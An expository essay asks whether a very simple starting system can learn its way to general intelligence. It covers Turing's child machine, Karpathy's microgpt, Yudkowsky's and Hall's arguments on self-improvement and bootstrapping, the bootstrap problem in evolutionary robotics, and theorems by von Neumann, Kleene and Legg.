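# Can a very simple starting system develop general intelligence?

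## What a starting system is, and four ways it can be simple

A learning machine is a machine whose behaviour changes with experience, so its builders don't have to specify in advance everything it will do. The proposal that such a machine could start with very little and learn its way to adult human ability goes back to Alan Turing (1950), a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science. His paper is best known for the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the last part of the paper, Turing discusses how to produce a machine that plays the game well.

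### Turing's child machine

Turing thought the main difficulty was programming. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well, which was about half of what he took the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to contain. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He wanted a faster method, because sixty people working at that pace every day for fifty years would produce roughly 1.1 billion digits, just enough if they never had to throw any away.

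His alternative started from the three sources of an adult mind: its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. Programmers could write the initial state, and teachers could provide the education. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. He expected teaching the machine to take about as much work as teaching a human child. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) later calculated that this teaching, at some fraction of one adult's time over twenty years, would take less than 1% of the labour of the sixty programmers.

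Turing hoped the mechanism was small but offered no evidence for it. He also left open how much to build into the child machine. It could be as simple as the general principles allow, or it could start with a complete system of logical inference, which it would then not have to learn. Muggleton, in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, reads Turing's paper as recommending building in the logical system, but Turing says only that opinions may vary.

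Turing also didn't expect the first attempt to work. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it. So in his scheme a human keeps redesigning the child machine, at least until one is found that learns well.

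Turing had already tried to teach one. As Proudfoot recounts in *Child machines*, it was a computing machine with an incomplete program. A "pain" signal cancelled lines that the machine had tentatively filled in, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. Turing had no suitable computer, so he used what he called paper machines, people who followed the rules with pencil and paper. He found the result disappointing, because the machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. His 1950 paper gives much of the reason. If the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their number. In Turing's example, a child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. He therefore wanted the teacher to have a second channel for giving instructions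 in a language.

### The parts of a starting system

A starting system is everything a learner has before it learns anything. It has five parts. The learning procedure is the rule by which experience changes the learner. Built-in knowledge is what the learner can do or assumes at the start. Capacity is how much it can store and compute. The environment is what it can observe and act on, including any teachers. Feedback is any signal of how well it did. Turing's notebook image covers only the first three, although his remarks about teaching show that he took the other two seriously.

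All five are small enough to take in at once in *microgpt*, a 200-line program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that builds a language model. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and can then write text by adding one predicted piece after another. A neural network is a large set of simple units, usually in layers, that turn an input into an output by multiplying and adding. The numbers they multiply by are the network's parameters, and training means adjusting them. The program compares the network's output with the right answer, calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would make the error larger or smaller, changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

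In *microgpt* the environment is a list of about 32,000 first names. The network has 4,192 parameters, which start as random numbers, and it guesses each name letter by letter. The 27 possibilities for each guess are the 26 letters and a marker for the beginning or end of a name. The feedback is the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the letter or marker that came next. A network that guesses blindly gives each possibility a chance of 1 in 27, for a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 rounds of training the loss is about 2.37, which corresponds to a chance of roughly 1 in 11. The network then produces made-up names that sound real, such as "karia" and "lenne". Karpathy wrote no rules about names into the program, and any that the network learned are hard to read from its parameters. Turing expected something like this when he wrote that the teacher would often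 be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil, a remark that *Formal Raising* (2026) treats as anticipating a central difficulty of modern neural networks.

In reinforcement learning, the feedback is less informative because nobody supplies the right answer. The system tries actions, receives a reward when things go well, and becomes more likely to repeat what preceded the reward, much as Turing's machine did with pleasure and pain. The limit Turing noticed still applies. In an interview that Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy recalled an early project at the company OpenAI on a system meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. A system that begins by pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers who build such systems today start from a language model.

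Any set of observations fits many explanations. The numbers 2, 4, 6, for example, could continue with 8 or with anything else. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations to others, and without one a learner could never get beyond the examples it had seen. The bias is often built into the learner's design. A convolutional network, a common type for images, applies the same small filter at every position in the picture. This design builds in the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting in the others.

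People disagree about how much such a bias limits a learner. Hall describes, but does not accept, the argument that any usable learner must have limited generality, because faster learning needs a stronger bias and a stronger bias narrows what the learner can learn. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that the assumptions humans are born with are the source of their ability to generalise, because those assumptions fit the world humans live in. Both positions accept that a bias makes a learner better at some problems and worse at others, but they differ on whether anybody needs those other problems solved.

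### Four meanings of "simple"

A starting system can be simple because its program is short, because it has little built-in knowledge, because its capacity is small, or because its environment offers little to learn from. The formal measure of the first is description length, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. People arguing about whether a simple start can lead to general intelligence often switch between these meanings, which matters because real systems are rarely simple in all four ways.

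A human newborn has a large brain and a very complicated design, the product of a long evolution, but it knows no words and hardly any facts. How little it knows is disputed. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) criticises Turing's blank notebook and credits infants with "start-up software", which includes expecting objects to persist and be solid and understanding that other people have goals. Some animals are born with far more. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) gives the example of a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of birth, which it could hardly do if it had to learn to use its legs by trial and error. But Patel points out that the few gigabytes of information in human DNA cannot describe every connection in a brain. Much of what the genes carry must therefore be instructions for growing something that learns.

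A language model before training is close to the opposite case, with a short program and an enormous environment. Willison (2023) describes nanoGPT, another of Karpathy's programs, which trains medium-sized language models in about 600 lines. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes nanochat, which covers every step from raw text to a working chatbot in roughly 8,000 lines. For about $48 of computing, nanochat produces a model on the level of GPT-2, which cost OpenAI around $43,000 to train in 2019. These line counts leave out the underlying software libraries, but *microgpt* uses no outside libraries, and Karpathy's view is that larger programs add only efficiency to it. The parameters begin as random numbers, so the network starts with no knowledge of language. Its environment is the training text, which Patel puts at 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for Meta's Llama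 3. Nearly all of that text comes from people who were already generally intelligent.

| Starting system | Program or design | Built-in knowledge | Capacity | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human newborn | Very complex | Little, but researchers dispute how little | Large | Rich: objects, people, speech |
| Large language model before training | Short | None about language | Billions of parameters | Trillions of tokens of human text |
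| *microgpt* before training | 200 lines | None about names | 4,192 parameters | 32,000 first names |

The systems in the last two rows have nearly the same learning procedure, so its length cannot explain why one ends up inventing names and the other can hold a conversation. The difference has to come mostly from capacity and environment.

It also matters which moment counts as the start. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Karpathy calls it "our crappy evolution". Engineers cannot rerun evolution, so they use documents from the internet to get a network past its random initial state, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. In an interview with Karpathy, Patel objected that evolution supplies a method for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining does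 both, and that the knowledge may even get in the way. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would skip pretraining. As Karpathy describes his position, Sutton wants something closer to Turing's child machine, which learns from its own interactions with the world without first imitating people. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, draws a similar distinction between pretrained models, which can pass for human in ordinary conversation, and the machines Turing imagined, which people would raise like children.

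The description of a network as a starting system depends on which moment counts as the start. Before pretraining, the network has almost no built-in knowledge and a very rich environment to learn from, but by the start of reinforcement learning it has a huge amount of built-in knowledge. It is therefore hard to assess a claim that a system "started from nothing" without knowing which moment is meant.

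### Bootstrapping, general ability and plateaus

Turing hoped for what he called "a sort of snowball effect", in which everything the machine learned would make the next thing easier to learn. This is usually called bootstrapping. A system bootstraps when it uses abilities it has already gained to gain further ones, without an outside designer adding the missing parts. If Turing's experimenter finds a weakness in the child machine and repairs it, the machine improves but has not bootstrapped. A machine can still bootstrap with the help of a teacher who only teaches, because teachers are part of the environment.

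General capability means competence across many kinds of task, including kinds the system was not built or trained for. The last condition matters because skill at particular tasks is weak evidence of general capability. *On the Measure of Intelligence* gives the example of a program that stores situations with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited examples, such a program could master any video game, but this would not prepare it for a different game. Designers can get the same effect by writing the answers in themselves. The paper therefore distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. Only success in the second kind rules out the possibility that the developers prepared the system for them.

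A capability is robust if the system stays competent when someone rewords the task, when conditions change, or when an opponent searches for weak points. *On the Measure of Intelligence* uses "robustness" for a weaker property, the ability to handle new examples of a familiar task. A system can be general without being robust in the stronger sense if it does passably at very many tasks but a clever opponent can make it fail at most of them.

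A plateau is the point at which a self-improving system keeps running but stops improving. Turing illustrated this with a comparison from nuclear physics. A neutron entering a pile of uranium from outside sets off a disturbance, which dies away if the pile is small and grows if the pile is above a critical size. He thought most human minds are like the small pile, because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. If each idea leads to *k* further ideas and *k* is below 1, the total is the finite sum of a geometric series, 1/(1 − *k*), which is two ideas when *k* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Turing asked whether a machine could be above the critical size, but admitted that the comparison was not an argument. Some later researchers concluded from experience that unlimited self-improvement is an illusion, which they named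 the "bootstrap fallacy".

The question is which kinds of simplicity, if any, prevent a starting system from ever reaching general capability, and which only slow it down. A kind of simplicity prevents general capability if the system would stay on its plateau however much longer it ran, and only slows the system down if more running time would eventually get it there. The two cases can look the same for years. Researchers can find out what is holding a stalled system back by changing one part of the starting system, keeping the rest the same, and running it again.

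## The argument that a start can be too simple, and what bootstrapping would require

Turing hoped that a machine would need very little mechanism to start learning. The objection is that a system needs machinery to grow, and if it lacks an essential piece, it may have no way to acquire it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection at length in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002, printed in 2007). He wanted to build a seed AI, his term for an AI designed to understand and improve its own design, but he thought self-improvement would become useful only after human programmers had built a mind with some general intelligence.

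### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence is a system of many interdependent subsystems. Each does an internal job, such as forming memories, and no single principle explains them all.
2. Taking one subsystem away can stop the whole. The heart is not an organ for chasing prey, but a human without a heart is dead, not merely a slower hunter.
3. "Primitive" does not mean "architecturally simple". An early AI may do everything badly, but it needs the right set of subsystems working together, which would make it "a complete but imbecilic mind".
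4. A system can improve itself only with the intelligence it already has. A weak one understands only small parts of itself, so at first it can do little more than tune those parts against measures that its programmers supply.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody can rely on "exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". Bootstrapping from an intelligent core might work, if someone could build one.

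Premise 2 describes a finished system, but the conclusion is about how a system grows. An experiment with evolving computer programs shows that a system can acquire its parts gradually and still end up unable to work without them. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started with a program of 50 instructions that could only copy itself. Copying errors changed the programs at random, and a program that performed a logical operation earned extra running time, so it copied itself faster. The hardest operation, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks the positions where they agree. In the population they studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. They disabled each instruction in turn and found that EQU depended on 35 of them. The original program had lacked 27 of those 35, and all but one of the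 27 had appeared in the lineage before any of its members could perform EQU. A logical operation is far simpler than a mind, but the result is enough to show that "the parts had to be there from the start" doesn't follow from "every part is necessary now".

Yudkowsky would not have disputed this, because he describes evolution in much the same way. He imagines an eye with five parts and a separate gene for each. If each gene occurred independently in 20% of a population, only one individual in 5⁵ = 3,125 would have a complete eye. One part therefore has to spread through a species before evolution can build on it, and it can spread only if it is already useful for something else. In his account, human ancestors accumulated complicated subsystems for other purposes until one combination happened to be generally intelligent. He concedes that evolution produced this result without general intelligence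 of its own, over a very long time, and that in theory a machine might do the same. He is therefore warning AI developers not to count on an unintelligent core to grow, rather than proving that it must stall.

### From compiler to self-improving mind

To show how little a weak system could do for itself, Yudkowsky divided self-improvement into stages. The lowest is the level of an optimising compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into machine instructions and makes the result run faster. A compiler can even process its own code. The new version is faster, but it makes the same improvements as the old one, so a second round gains nothing. He used several scales, three of which are combined here:

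| Stage | What the AI can do with code | How far its improvements go | Who drives progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed it up without changing the method | Fixed routines run until they find nothing more | Programmers |
| 2 | Exchange one method for another with the same purpose | More computing finds more, but each equal gain costs several times the last | Programmers, while the AI improves a few components |
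| 3 | Invent new methods and test them on simple measures of usefulness | There is always something to improve, but only programmers open up new kinds of improvement | Mostly programmers, though the AI does a significant share of the work |
| 4 | Design new processes from an understanding of how the parts produce intelligence | Some gains make the AI smart enough to see new kinds of improvement | Both, though programmers are better or have more time |

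A system can be at different stages on different scales. Open-ended improvement comes after the fourth stage and could continue without any programmers. Whether a system gets that far depends on what Yudkowsky calls the ladder question, which is whether the improvements at each level make enough new ones possible to reach the next. This is Turing's idea of a critical size, applied to improvements instead of ideas. Yudkowsky said he had no idea where the critical point lay, but he expected a supposed AI without considerable intelligence to remain permanently at the level of a compiler.

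The scale for working with code describes programs that improve themselves by understanding their code. Evolution changes genes without understanding them, and neural network training adjusts millions of numbers without understanding what they do. Neither process fits on the scale, so a system could fail to get past the scale's first stage and still improve a great deal by other means.

Yudkowsky later withdrew part of the case. In *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he no longer called intelligence complex unless he could say what in particular was complex about it. He thought that without such detail, the word explains no more than "magic" does. This weakens premise 1, because citing "many interdependent subsystems" gives little support until somebody names the subsystems and shows that each is necessary. The 2002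 essay proposes a list, but in 2006 he defended it only as a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

He still defended his distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, an unchanging process works on a growing stock of material, as human brains do with culture. In strong self-improvement, the gains also improve the process that produces them. Humans can't make their neurons run faster by thinking, but an AI might be able to redesign its equivalent of neurons.

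The post also contains an amendment that supports simple starts more than Yudkowsky acknowledged. He had come to think that organisms must have begun with complete circuits, "simple neural thermostats" that crudely did several mental jobs at once, because an animal cannot survive with half a control system. But a thermostat is architecturally simple as well as complete, so if the first step can be something like one, premise 3 requires much less than it seemed to.

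Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, had suggested in the same exchange that the top level of a mind could be a small, fixed piece of code. It would choose among proposals from lower levels, as an auctioneer simply picks the highest bid, and all the growth would happen below it. Yudkowsky answered that the whole system could still improve itself whether or not its top level was simple. That is a fair defence of strong self-improvement, but it would allow the permanent core to be very short. By 2017, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, he was treating self-improvement as only one part of the broader question of how a system's power grows with resources and further optimisation.

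### Stalled baby machines and the bitter lesson

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, criticised simple starts because of how actual projects had turned out. *Part VI. Common Sense*, a 2005 draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, discusses attempts to build a "baby-machine" that begins with simple ways of learning and later develops more powerful ones. Each system made progress at first and then stopped extending itself. Minsky suspected that they usually stalled because they failed to develop good new ways to represent knowledge. The form in which a system stores what it knows can matter more than practice. For example, someone who knows only Roman numerals will find long multiplication hard however often they try it.

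Even a system able to invent a better representation might not adopt it. Minsky points out that a new technique gives worse results than a familiar one until the user is good at it, so a learner that always prefers what works best today will never switch. He adds that the better a system already works, the more likely a change is to make it worse. A system that learns new rules too freely also accumulates irrelevant ones, unless it can work out which of its actions contributed to a success.

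Minsky rejected only baby machines that began by "starting from scratch", because he thought human infants are born with intricate ways of learning, including ways to construct new ways of thinking. He suggested that anyone who doubted this try teaching a kitten calculus. But his explanation of the stalled projects was only a suspicion, and one prediction he based on similar reasoning has failed. He expected that very large neural networks would never develop much cleverness, because they represent all their knowledge as numbers. Large language models represent their knowledge this way, yet they became cleverer than he expected.

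In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. Researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. According to Sutton, this always helps at first, but the programs later plateau, and general methods that exploit growing computer power overtake them. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that developers should build in only methods for discovering things, rather than what people have already discovered.

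Sutton agrees with Yudkowsky that the contents of a mind are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", but concludes that developers should leave them out because nobody could finish putting them in. He and Minsky both want to build in ways of learning, so they disagree less than it seems. The disagreement is sharp over particular items, however. Sutton says developers should not build in objects and other agents, among other things, and these are central to the "start-up software" that *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* attributes to infants.

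Sutton's cases are strong evidence about built-in knowledge in single subjects, but each had a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word, which general intelligence lacks. People also chose and redesigned the general methods between successes, so the field improved without any one system bootstrapping. Sutton's argument also doesn't support starting with small capacity, because he recommends combining little built-in knowledge with an enormous and growing amount of computation.

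### Hall on the "bootstrap fallacy"

Researchers who speak of a bootstrap fallacy point to decades of learning programs that stopped improving. Hall accepts that record but asks whether every possible machine would do the same. He calls a learner universal if it is capable enough to improve itself without limit. Turing needed less, because he would have been satisfied with a child machine that grew to adult human ability and then never improved further.

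Hall's first argument against universality comes from animals. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each species has a clear ceiling, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI however long they work on it. Humans also learn many things in fixed phases, as children do with language, and then level off. This is good evidence that a learner can plateau permanently, but poor evidence that simplicity is the cause, because a chimpanzee has a large, intricate brain and, as Hall notes, almost the same genes as a human. Minsky's kitten also starts life with a great deal of built-in machinery and still can't learn calculus, so these animals must lack something more specific than complexity.

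The argument from experience goes back to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field and whose proposal listed self-improvement among its topics. According to Hall, the systems that followed either learned from experience but only within an area fixed in advance, or were general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest to the goal, but they also stalled. Hall was writing in 2007, and his evidence concerns the methods people had tried on the computers they had. It supports caution about similar methods, but not a conclusion about all possible ones.

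More depends on the argument from inductive bias, the supposed trade-off between fast learning and generality. An example that MIRI uses in its reply to Chollet makes it possible to check this. Suppose three predictors watch a coin that lands heads 73% of the time:

- A predictor with the figure 0.73 built in is right from the first flip, but it stays wrong forever if somebody changes the coin.
- Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from probability theory, starts with no such figure. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). It gets close to 73% within a couple of hundred flips, and it would adapt just as well to a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.
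- A person does about as well as the rule on these coins, and can also notice when a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule never will. It settles on a probability of one third for heads and stays there however long the sequence runs.

Laplace's rule needs a few hundred extra flips because its bias is weaker, but the weaker bias also makes it much more general, so a large gain in generality can require little extra data. The repeating sequence shows a more serious danger, because the rule cannot express that regularity at all and so will never find it, however much experience it gets. The argument therefore holds against particular learners, but it does not show that every usable learner will miss a regularity that matters in the real world.

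Hall himself replies that a group can get around its members' biases. A scientific community can try many ways of thinking and keep the ones that fit, even if each scientist is stuck in one. This is part of the argument he finds most compelling. He sees no upper limit to what science as a whole can learn, even though each individual has limited memory and eventually dies, and its theories have gone far beyond human intuition. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. He concludes that universality is possible and that at least one example exists.

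The scientific community is fairly good evidence against the bootstrap fallacy, although the claim of "no upper limit" extrapolates from a few centuries of growth. It is almost worthless as evidence for simple starts, because its members are educated adults with human brains, so it bootstraps from an intelligent core, as Yudkowsky recommended. It is also weak self-improvement in his sense, because the brains stay the same while the knowledge grows.

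Evolution is the better case. Like AM, it searches for new structures and builds on those it finds, and every addition gives it more possibilities to search. Hall reasons that it should therefore have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, some mechanism must keep the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and programmers might be able to copy it. The central point is sound, since a process with no intelligence of its own did eventually produce general intelligence. But one success is weak evidence about the odds, because anyone who asks the question must belong to a lineage in which evolution succeeded. Evolution also had a whole planet for an environment and billions of years to run, so it was not a small start in every sense.

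### What bootstrapping requires

If evolution could start without intelligence, then the stalled programs must have lacked something other than intelligence. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Tom Schaul (2024) gives three conditions under which an agent in a closed system can master any capability. The feedback must be informative and reward what the agent's designers want, the agent's experience must be broad enough, and the agent must have enough capacity. To get from one ability to the next, a learner must meet five more specific requirements, none of which calls for a long program.

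A learner needs a first success that it can reach by chance. Evolutionary robotics, which applies the principle of natural selection to robots, shows why. As *Evolutionary robotics* describes the method, the first generation of candidates is usually random. The computer gives each candidate a fitness score, selects the better ones, varies them and repeats the process. Suppose the task is to cross a room and pick up a ball. Randomly generated controllers will mostly make a robot twitch or spin, and if only a successful pick-up counts, every candidate scores zero. The computer then has no basis for choosing among them, so new generations keep appearing, but the scores stay flat and the population drifts at random. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem, and *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* (2015) describes it as the main cause of failure on complex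 tasks.

Robot designers have several ways around the problem, and each changes a different part of the starting system. *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics* (2010) mentions rewarding easier stages first, such as walking before running, which changes the feedback. Designers can also put some competent candidates into the first generation, which adds built-in knowledge. They can make candidates compete with each other, so that one wins even when both are terrible and the scores differ from the first round. Or they can reward a robot for ending up somewhere few others have reached, whether or not it is near the goal. A robot that cannot solve the task can still earn that reward.

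Feedback also has to score better candidates above worse ones, and scores can differ without doing this. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) distinguishes the bootstrap problem from deception, in which the score leads the search the wrong way. For example, a robot that earns points for being close to a maze's exit may learn to press against the wall next to it, even though the only way out starts with moving away. The scores rise at first, then level off with the candidates all stuck in the same dead end. Running the search longer doesn't help if every small step out lowers the score.

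Once the learner has made a start, it needs intermediate tasks of gradually increasing difficulty. Suppose that a task requires ten sub-skills and that a random attempt gets each one right one time in ten, independently of the others. If only the complete task earns a reward, the chance of success on any attempt is (1/10)¹⁰, so the learner needs about 10¹⁰ tries on average. If each sub-skill earns its own reward and the learner keeps it, ten tries for each of ten skills come to about 100. Between these extremes, the cost depends on how many skills the learner must get right together before it earns anything:

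| Skills needed for each reward | Average number of tries | Time at one try per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 × 10 = 100 | Under 2 minutes |
| 2 | 5 × 100 = 500 | About 8 minutes |
| 5 | 2 × 100,000 = 200,000 | Over 2 days |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | Over 300 years |

The widest gap between rewards accounts for nearly all the tries. If five skills earn separate rewards and the other five pay off only together, the first five take about 50 tries and the rest about 100,000. The learner improves quickly and then appears to stop improving. Faster computers help only up to a point. At a million tries per second, learning ten skills with a single reward takes less than three hours (10¹⁰ tries), but learning thirty takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ years (10³⁰ tries). With a reward for each skill, thirty skills take only about 300 tries.

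The example assumes that each skill can earn a reward by itself, which premise 2 of Yudkowsky's argument gives reason to doubt. Lenski and colleagues tested whether such rewards matter with their evolving programs. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded eight simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU. The programs needed rewards for enough of the simpler operations, but no particular one was essential. In 360 more populations, one or two of the simpler operations earned nothing, and 124 of those populations still evolved EQU.

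A suitable task is of little use if almost every change breaks the system, so bootstrapping also needs a representation in which small changes are often useful. Hall quotes John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, marvelling that genes can describe such a great variety of animals and yet produce so many interesting differences through small changes. Ordinary computer code is much easier to break, since one wrong character can stop a program from running. The programs in Lenski's experiment jumped to a matching pattern of instructions instead of a numbered position, because numbered jumps break more easily when copying errors add or remove a line. Most mutations were still harmful or neutral, but the small fraction that helped was enough for the programs to improve.

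When a representation is the obstacle, the learner keeps producing new variants, but fewer and fewer of them are any good. This problem may get worse as the system grows. Minsky observes that the more the parts of a system interact, the more likely any change is to have serious side effects. Yudkowsky gives the genetic code as an example. It has 64 three-letter "words" for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so it could encode more amino acids. But changing the meaning of one word would damage proteins throughout the organism, and evolution cannot make the millions of simultaneous corrections needed to prevent that.

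Finally, the learner has to keep old skills while it learns new ones. Suppose again that there are ten sub-skills with a reward for each, but that on every try the learner has a 5% chance of losing each skill it already has. It gains a new skill on one try in ten. Once it has two skills, it loses one about as often, since 2 × 5% = 10%, so it hovers around two skills and rarely has all ten at once. A test of all ten would show this plateau, but an observer who watched only the newest skill would see constant learning. Small capacity makes such losses more likely, because a learner without room for another skill can only store it by overwriting something it has already learned.

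Retention doesn't have to be perfect. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU in Lenski's experiment, 20 destroyed at least one simpler operation. In the most closely studied population, the mutation just before EQU appeared had also knocked out a simpler operation, and reversing that mutation made EQU disappear. That lineage later recovered what it had lost and performed all nine operations. It could recover because programs still received running time for the old operations, so any program that regained one had an advantage. A learner whose environment no longer contains its old tasks gets no such reward for relearning them.

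## What mathematics proves about simple learners

The requirements for bootstrapping set no minimum size for the starting system. Mathematical results that seem to set one, or to show that a small system can never contain more than it began with, allow much more than their short summaries suggest. Each result depends on exact definitions of "small" and "learning".

### A critical size for machines that build machines

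In lectures from 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine can build something more complicated than itself, and tried to reconcile the evidence from factories with the evidence from animals. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it, plus rules for building it, so each generation ought to be simpler than the last. But animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and their remote ancestors were far simpler. Arthur Burks later reconstructed the lectures from a poor transcript for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966).

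He imagined machines floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. There are about a dozen kinds of part, such as girders, muscles and switches that work like simple neurons. A machine can catch parts and join them together. His design has four components:

- A constructor, A, reads the description of any machine X and builds X, using up the description as it goes.
- A copier, B, turns one description into two without interpreting it.
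- A controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order.
- A description, φ(X), is a chain of parts that serves as a punched tape.

The controller first makes B copy φ(X). It then makes A build X from one copy, attaches the other copy to X, and releases the pair. If the tape describes A + B + C, the result is a new A + B + C with its own tape, so the machine has reproduced. A machine that had to contain a description of everything in it would also need a description of that description, and so on without end. This design avoids the problem because the tape describes only the machine, and B can copy the tape without a description of it. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, compares the two uses of the tape to how cells both translate DNA into proteins and copy it for their offspring.

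The same design can produce a machine with more parts than its parent if the tape describes A + B + C + D, where D is any other machine. But von Neumann accepted that a description is as complex as the thing it describes, so the complexity of D was already on the tape. Anything new has to come from random changes to the tape. A change in the section for D passes to later generations, while a change in the section for A, B or C usually leaves the next generation sterile.

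Von Neumann concluded that a machine needs a certain number of parts to build others as complex as itself or more so, and that machines below this critical size can build only simpler ones. He guessed that the number was in the millions but admitted he had no good estimate. His design is strong evidence that machines above the critical size are possible, but it doesn't prove that every smaller machine must fail. Proving that would have required a definition of complexity, which he didn't have. He called his concept of "complication" vague and unscientific, and described it as "the potentiality to do things". He expected a proper definition to come from studying examples, as it had for energy and entropy.

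He also warned that the critical number depends on the choice of parts, and it can be tiny when the parts are more powerful. The ancestor of the evolving programs of Lenski and colleagues had only 50 instructions, but each instruction did far more than a girder or a switch, and the computer that ran the programs did the rest of the work. Rocha makes the general point that descriptions can be shorter when the parts already do more. A critical size therefore depends on the environment as much as on the machine.

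### A threshold for self-improving language models

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, look for a similar threshold in AI systems that improve themselves. In their account, the threshold depends on whether a system can obtain and use an adequate description of whatever it is trying to improve, not on how many parts the system has. They call this introspection, meaning that a system can simulate its own operation, and they make no claim about consciousness.

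Zhang and colleagues build on Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938. For any computable procedure *f* that turns one program into another, the theorem guarantees that some program *e* behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does, so *e* acts as if it had access to its own text. The researchers choose an *f* that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates what happened and writes a modified version. The theorem then implies that some program does all this to itself. The modified version can do the same, which gives a sequence of programs that each rewrite themselves.

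They prove that a suitable series of changes can turn such a program into any other program. They also prove a partial converse, that a finite, self-contained program that can deliberately change every part of itself must include a description of itself and an interpreter for that description. These results show which changes a system can make, but not that it will find good ones. One construction in the proof accepts every change and works through all possible additions in order of length. Another theorem shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement. This structure would be a real threshold if self-improvement could continue only in systems that have it, but they acknowledge that this is a conjecture.

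The conjecture may not apply to general capability. People can't read the connections in their own brains, and organisms can't read their own genes, but science and evolution have kept producing new abilities. Training changes every parameter of a neural network, although the network contains no description of itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that language models cannot inspect all their parameters while they run, but a system may not need to. The training program and its data also describe the network, since rerunning the training can in principle recreate it, and an AI agent could edit both. Much of their evidence that self-improvement stalls comes from studies in 2023 and 2024 of models much weaker than today's. The conjecture is more plausible for what Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement, in which a system redesigns the process that improves it.

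### The sequence that defeats a predictor

Description length provides the measure of complexity that von Neumann lacked. Legg used it to prove a minimum complexity for one kind of learner in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2018, the current version of a 2006 paper).

The learner is a predictor, a program that reads the start of a sequence of bits (0s and 1s) and guesses the next one. It must always give an answer. It has learned a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data. K(*p*), the description length of a predictor *p*, is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes the same guesses. The theorem is that if a predictor *p* learns every sequence of description length *n* or less, then K(*p*) > *n* − *c*, where *c* is the same for every *n* and *p*.

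The proof constructs a sequence on which the predictor is always wrong:

1. Take any predictor *p*, find out what it guesses before it has seen anything, and make the first bit the opposite. Show it that bit, make the second bit the opposite of its next guess, and continue in the same way forever.
2. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong, so it never learns the sequence.
3. A program can write the sequence if it contains *p* and an instruction to run *p* on the bits so far and write the opposite of its guess. The instruction has a fixed length *c*, so the description length of the sequence is at most K(*p*) + *c*.
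4. If *p* learns every sequence of description length *n* or less, this sequence must have a description length greater than *n*. Therefore *n* < K(*p*) + *c*.

For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The construction gives the simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A programmer could add a rule for alternating bits, but the new predictor would fail on a different sequence.

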